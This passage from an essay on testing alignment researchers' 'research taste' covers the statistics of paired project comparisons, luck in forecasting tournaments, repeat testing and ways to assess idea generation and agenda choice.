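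The calculation assumes that each group gives one answer per pair, such as its majority choice. Recruiting more forecasters may make that answer more accurate, but it is no substitute for adding projects, because a thousand judgments of fifty pairs are still evidence about only fifty outcomes.

Unreliable outcomes further increase the number of pairs needed. If bad luck or bad execution makes the worse project win 20% of the time, a researcher who picks the better project 60% of the time will appear to do so only 56% of the time. Distinguishing that researcher from someone who is guessing takes about 540 pairs instead of 194, so running each project twice could be worth the money.

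Experiments that computers can run and score would be much cheaper. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) introduces a set of more than 5,000 questions about whether training a model on certain data will make it misbehave in a certain way. But the questions come from only 32 datasets and 17 models. If one dataset tends to cause misbehavior in every model, someone who understands that dataset will get hundreds of questions right. The set therefore contains far fewer than 5,000 independent tests.

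### Lucky forecasters

The calculations so far compare whole groups. A funder may prefer to find the best individual, which is riskier because a high score can come from luck. If 100 people judge 194 pairs by tossing coins, the luckiest will be right about 59% of the time, which is almost the same score we would expect from someone skilled enough to be right 60% of the time.

Luck can decide who wins a forecasting tournament even when contestants give careful probabilities. In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous (2019) simulated tournaments with 300 contestants and 100 questions, in which the contestants' typical errors ranged from zero to 30 percentage points. The winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the most accurate never won. The best contestants gave nearly identical forecasts and so scored nearly the same, while the less accurate ones' forecasts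 varied more and a few erred, by luck, towards what happened. The effect weakened when even the best contestants made sizeable errors, as alignment researchers surely would. Aldous also assumed that contestants' errors are unrelated, which is unlikely among people who read the same papers.

MacKay won a football forecasting tournament in his mathematics department in 2010, but concludes that he probably got lucky. His average score was only 0.002 better than that of the runner-up, who had copied the bookmakers' odds, the tournament's equivalent of a fluency baseline. MacKay calculates that if two people's probabilities typically differ by 0.1 over 100 questions, a gap of more than 0.02 between their average scores would be hard to attribute to luck.

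The remedy is to test the top scorers again on new projects. Someone with real skill should again be right about 60% of the time. A lucky guesser's expected score is 50%, with only about a 0.3% chance of reaching 60% on another 194 pairs. The new projects should also depend on different methods from those in the first round. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a question set in which many answers depended on who won the 2024 US presidential election, so a forecaster could score highly by assuming that one candidate would win. If half the alignment pairs depend on whether sparse autoencoders work, someone could score highly in the same way, and a second round about sparse autoencoders would not reveal this.

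### Unpopular forecasts, stability and transfer

The best evidence of taste would come from pairs where a researcher disagrees with both the model and the well-read outsiders and is right, because fluency cannot explain those successes. Suppose a researcher disagrees with both on 40 of the 194 pairs and is right on 26 of them. Someone guessing at random would get at least 26 right about 4% of the time, so the result is promising but needs a second round of testing.

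The test must count every departure, including the ones that failed. In *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang argue that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgment, since people who often make wild predictions will occasionally be right. They examined three years of interest-rate and inflation forecasts in the Wall Street Journal. The experts who had big successes by going against the consensus were the worst forecasters over the long term, according to Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*. The test should therefore include the full record of alignment researchers who are famous for one early, unpopular bet.

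Stable performance over several years would also be evidence of taste. The Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, chose the top 2% of forecasters as its superforecasters after a season of about nine months and more than 100 questions (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023, *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*). *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that their accuracy stayed high for the next two years, which luck alone would not produce. But the project had put them in elite teams, and working with other good forecasters may have helped. In a test of individual taste, people should work alone in every round.

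Testing researchers on unfamiliar topics would help show what kind of skill they have. For example, an interpretability researcher could take a quiz on the literature about debate between models, then judge projects in that area. If she still beats outsiders who know that literature better, she probably has the general judgment that Nanda believes in. If her advantage disappears, she may have the narrower expertise that Kahneman and Klein describe, which would still be useful to anyone funding interpretability. Success on unfamiliar topics is plausible, since the superforecasters did well on many subjects. Atanasov and Himmelstein also list five kinds of evidence about forecasting skill, roughly in order of how well each predicts it, and put knowledge tests and other measures of expertise last.

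### Generating ideas and changing course

One objection to the whole design is that researchers rarely choose between two finished proposals. Someone might be no better than an outsider at ranking other people's ideas but still come up with much better ideas of their own.

Having good ideas and judging them seem to be different abilities. In *Balancing on the Creative High-Wire*, Berg (2016) asked circus professionals to predict how well new acts would do. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Who's the Better Judge of a Good Idea*, creators judged their own acts poorly but judged other people's better than managers did. Berg suggests that creators spend more time on divergent thinking, which may help them see unusual ways for an idea to succeed. If this holds in research, a ranking test would detect part of what makes someone good at having ideas, as long as nobody ranks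 their own proposals.

Testing idea generation directly is better. A commenter on *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* suggested describing a problem as it stood before anyone had solved it, asking people and models for an approach, and seeing whose proposal was closest to what eventually worked. This test is easy to run, but a different approach that would have worked just as well would get no credit.

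A fairer version would pair 194 researchers with 194 outsiders who had similar quiz scores and give everyone the same problems and papers. Each person would propose one project, and randomly assigned teams would carry out all 388. If the researcher's idea won in 60% of pairs, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This would show whether researchers as a group have better ideas, but not which researchers have the best ones. Comparing two individuals this way would require 194 ideas from each, which would take about 65 years for someone who starts three projects a year.

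Testing judgment about when to change course would require another step. Teams could pause halfway and write up their results, including anything odd. Researchers and outsiders would then recommend whether to continue, stop or investigate something else. Where they disagreed, one team would follow the researcher's advice and another the outsider's. The low self-ratings that led to the discovery of emergent misalignment would have been a good test case. The method is expensive because it needs two teams for each disagreement, and a study of a few hundred projects may include few odd results that lead to important discoveries.

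### From short experiments to agendas

The other objection is harder to answer. All these projects last a few months, and skill at choosing them may not carry over to choosing research agendas, which depend more on future models and on whether other people join in.

The organisers could get some evidence by including projects of different lengths, such as two weeks, three months and a year. If researchers' lead over the fluency baseline fell from ten points on the shortest projects to five on the middle ones and zero on the longest, a funder should not rely on their test scores when choosing agendas. A steady lead would be encouraging, although a year is much shorter than most agendas and the test would include the fewest projects of that length.

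Participants could also record forecasts about whole agendas, with dates and criteria, to be scored five years later. There are too few agendas to identify skilled individuals this way, but the scores could show whether the people who did best on short projects were, as a group, better than the rest at predicting which agendas would produce methods that developers use. However, teams cannot be assigned to agendas at random, so the forecasts might be partly self-fulfilling.
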